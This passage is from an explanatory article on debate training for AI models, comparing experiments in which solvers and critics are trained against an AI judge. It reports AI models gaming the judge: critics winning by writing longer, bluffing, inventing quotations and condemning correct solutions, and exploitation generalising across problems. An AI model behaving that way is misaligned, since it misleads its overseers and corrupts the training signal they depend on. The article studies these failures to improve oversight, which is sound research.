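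The difference in peaks probably understates the practical benefit of debate. The researchers found the lone solver's peak by comparing its answers with the correct ones. A developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training, and would probably train too long and get a worse model. Under debate, stopping late did little harm.

The stability is harder to interpret because the debate solver was trained differently from the lone solver. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, by three quarters. Only half of each batch of examples trained the solver's role. After the same number of steps, the debate solver had therefore been under less pressure to find the judge's weaknesses than the lone solver. A lone solver trained at the lower rate would make a fairer comparison. However, slower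 learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would not obviously produce a higher peak.

A test with a weaker judge supports the same conclusion. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem unaided. Its MCC then held up best when the solver could answer the critic, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, solvers nearly matched the accuracy they had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic. The rebuttal had not helped with the ordinary judge.

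Simpler remedies failed. The researchers showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The solver exploited the judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, which then fell sharply. Adding a critic that did not learn during training gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

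That last result does not fit well with a 2026 experiment by Gould and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues also discuss. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several drafts instead of training, and found that a critic raised accuracy but optimising the critic raised it little further. The two experiments leave it unclear how much a critic has to learn.

Exploiting the judge also generalised to new problems better than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver rewarded for correct answers lost a good deal of its performance on problems it had not seen, while the solver rewarded by the judge lost much less of its reward. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same across problems, while the mathematics varies. If they are right, a few questions on which a judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour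 on many others.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor whichever side wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

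Although the usual instructions told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A critic told to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Some objections identified real gaps, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

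Training with the reward could also override harmful instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

In a similar 2026 experiment, which Kenton's team discusses, Wells and colleagues found that the critic exploited the judge throughout training. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, sometimes after first appearing to agree with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver still became more accurate. With a weak judge, it did better than a solver trained without a critic, but worse than one trained on correct answers. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the versions did not clearly differ. The main results come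 from a single run of each version.

The table of invented figures shows how accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. The judge's MCC is about the same in the last two rows, but the solver has more incentive to be correct when the critic is exploiting the judge. A correct solution is then 17 percentage points more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, compared with 9 points when the solver is exploiting the judge. A solver can still do better by being right even when the judge rejects nearly everything. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected correct and wrong solutions equally often, the solver would learn nothing, which may be what happened in the runs that collapsed.

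*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that when a judge accepts a wrong answer, the model learns that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

Several differences could explain why one team emphasises less exploitation and the other more:

- **The problems.** Wells's team used an easier collection that its model could already mostly solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team had to handicap the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own problems left more room for both the solver and the critic to improve.
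- **The models.** Kenton's team used more capable models for both the debaters and the judge, and the debaters could reason privately at length.
- **The critic's space.** A critique in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could run to 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words. That is about four times the longest limit in Kenton's main runs.

The two studies changed all of these at once, so they cannot show which mattered most. But they agree more than their headline results suggest, because the critics in Kenton's study also exploited the judge when they had the opportunity.

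A word limit stops the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it also leaves no room to explain a subtle error, and an obfuscated argument might need a long reply or have no adequate reply at all. Kenton and colleagues accept this drawback and would prefer rules, or stronger judges, that made such a tight limit unnecessary.

They also found that knowing the truth did not make a critic good at conveying it. In a separate test, they trained the critic using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic for the critic to learn from. Goldman's novice faces the same obstacle with two human experts, since the better-informed expert still has to convince the novice.

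### Whether the results apply to human judges

The judges in all three debate-training experiments were AI models, so whether debate training would also protect human judges is untested. People might be less impressed by length or by claims of success within a solution, and more easily misled by something the AI judges ignored. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a much more capable system could fail in different ways.

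One reason for the lack of human experiments is the time they would take. The training runs by Wells and colleagues produced 512 debates per step for about 100 steps. At ten minutes a debate, human judges would need roughly 8,500 hours for one run, compared with 150 hours for Wen's whole human study.

A cheaper test would use an AI judge during training and human judges only afterwards. Researchers could train one solver with a critic and another without, save copies of each at several stages, and ask people to judge their solutions under a time limit, as Wen's evaluators did. If debate protects human judges too, they should accept fewer wrong solutions from the solver trained with a critic.

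Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that in future training, current AI systems rather than people will judge the next generation's individual answers, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. A single attempt at a long task can already run to millions of tokens, too much for a person to assess quickly. The auditors would then be the non-expert judges, and they would need a way to notice errors the AI judge missed.

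Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for these experiments, because every problem has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues think that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument in subjects without definite answers. But their task may have been harder than necessary, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. A solver can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, so even after a critic exposed a faulty step, the judge might have to solve the problem again. Debate was originally meant to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one step she could check.
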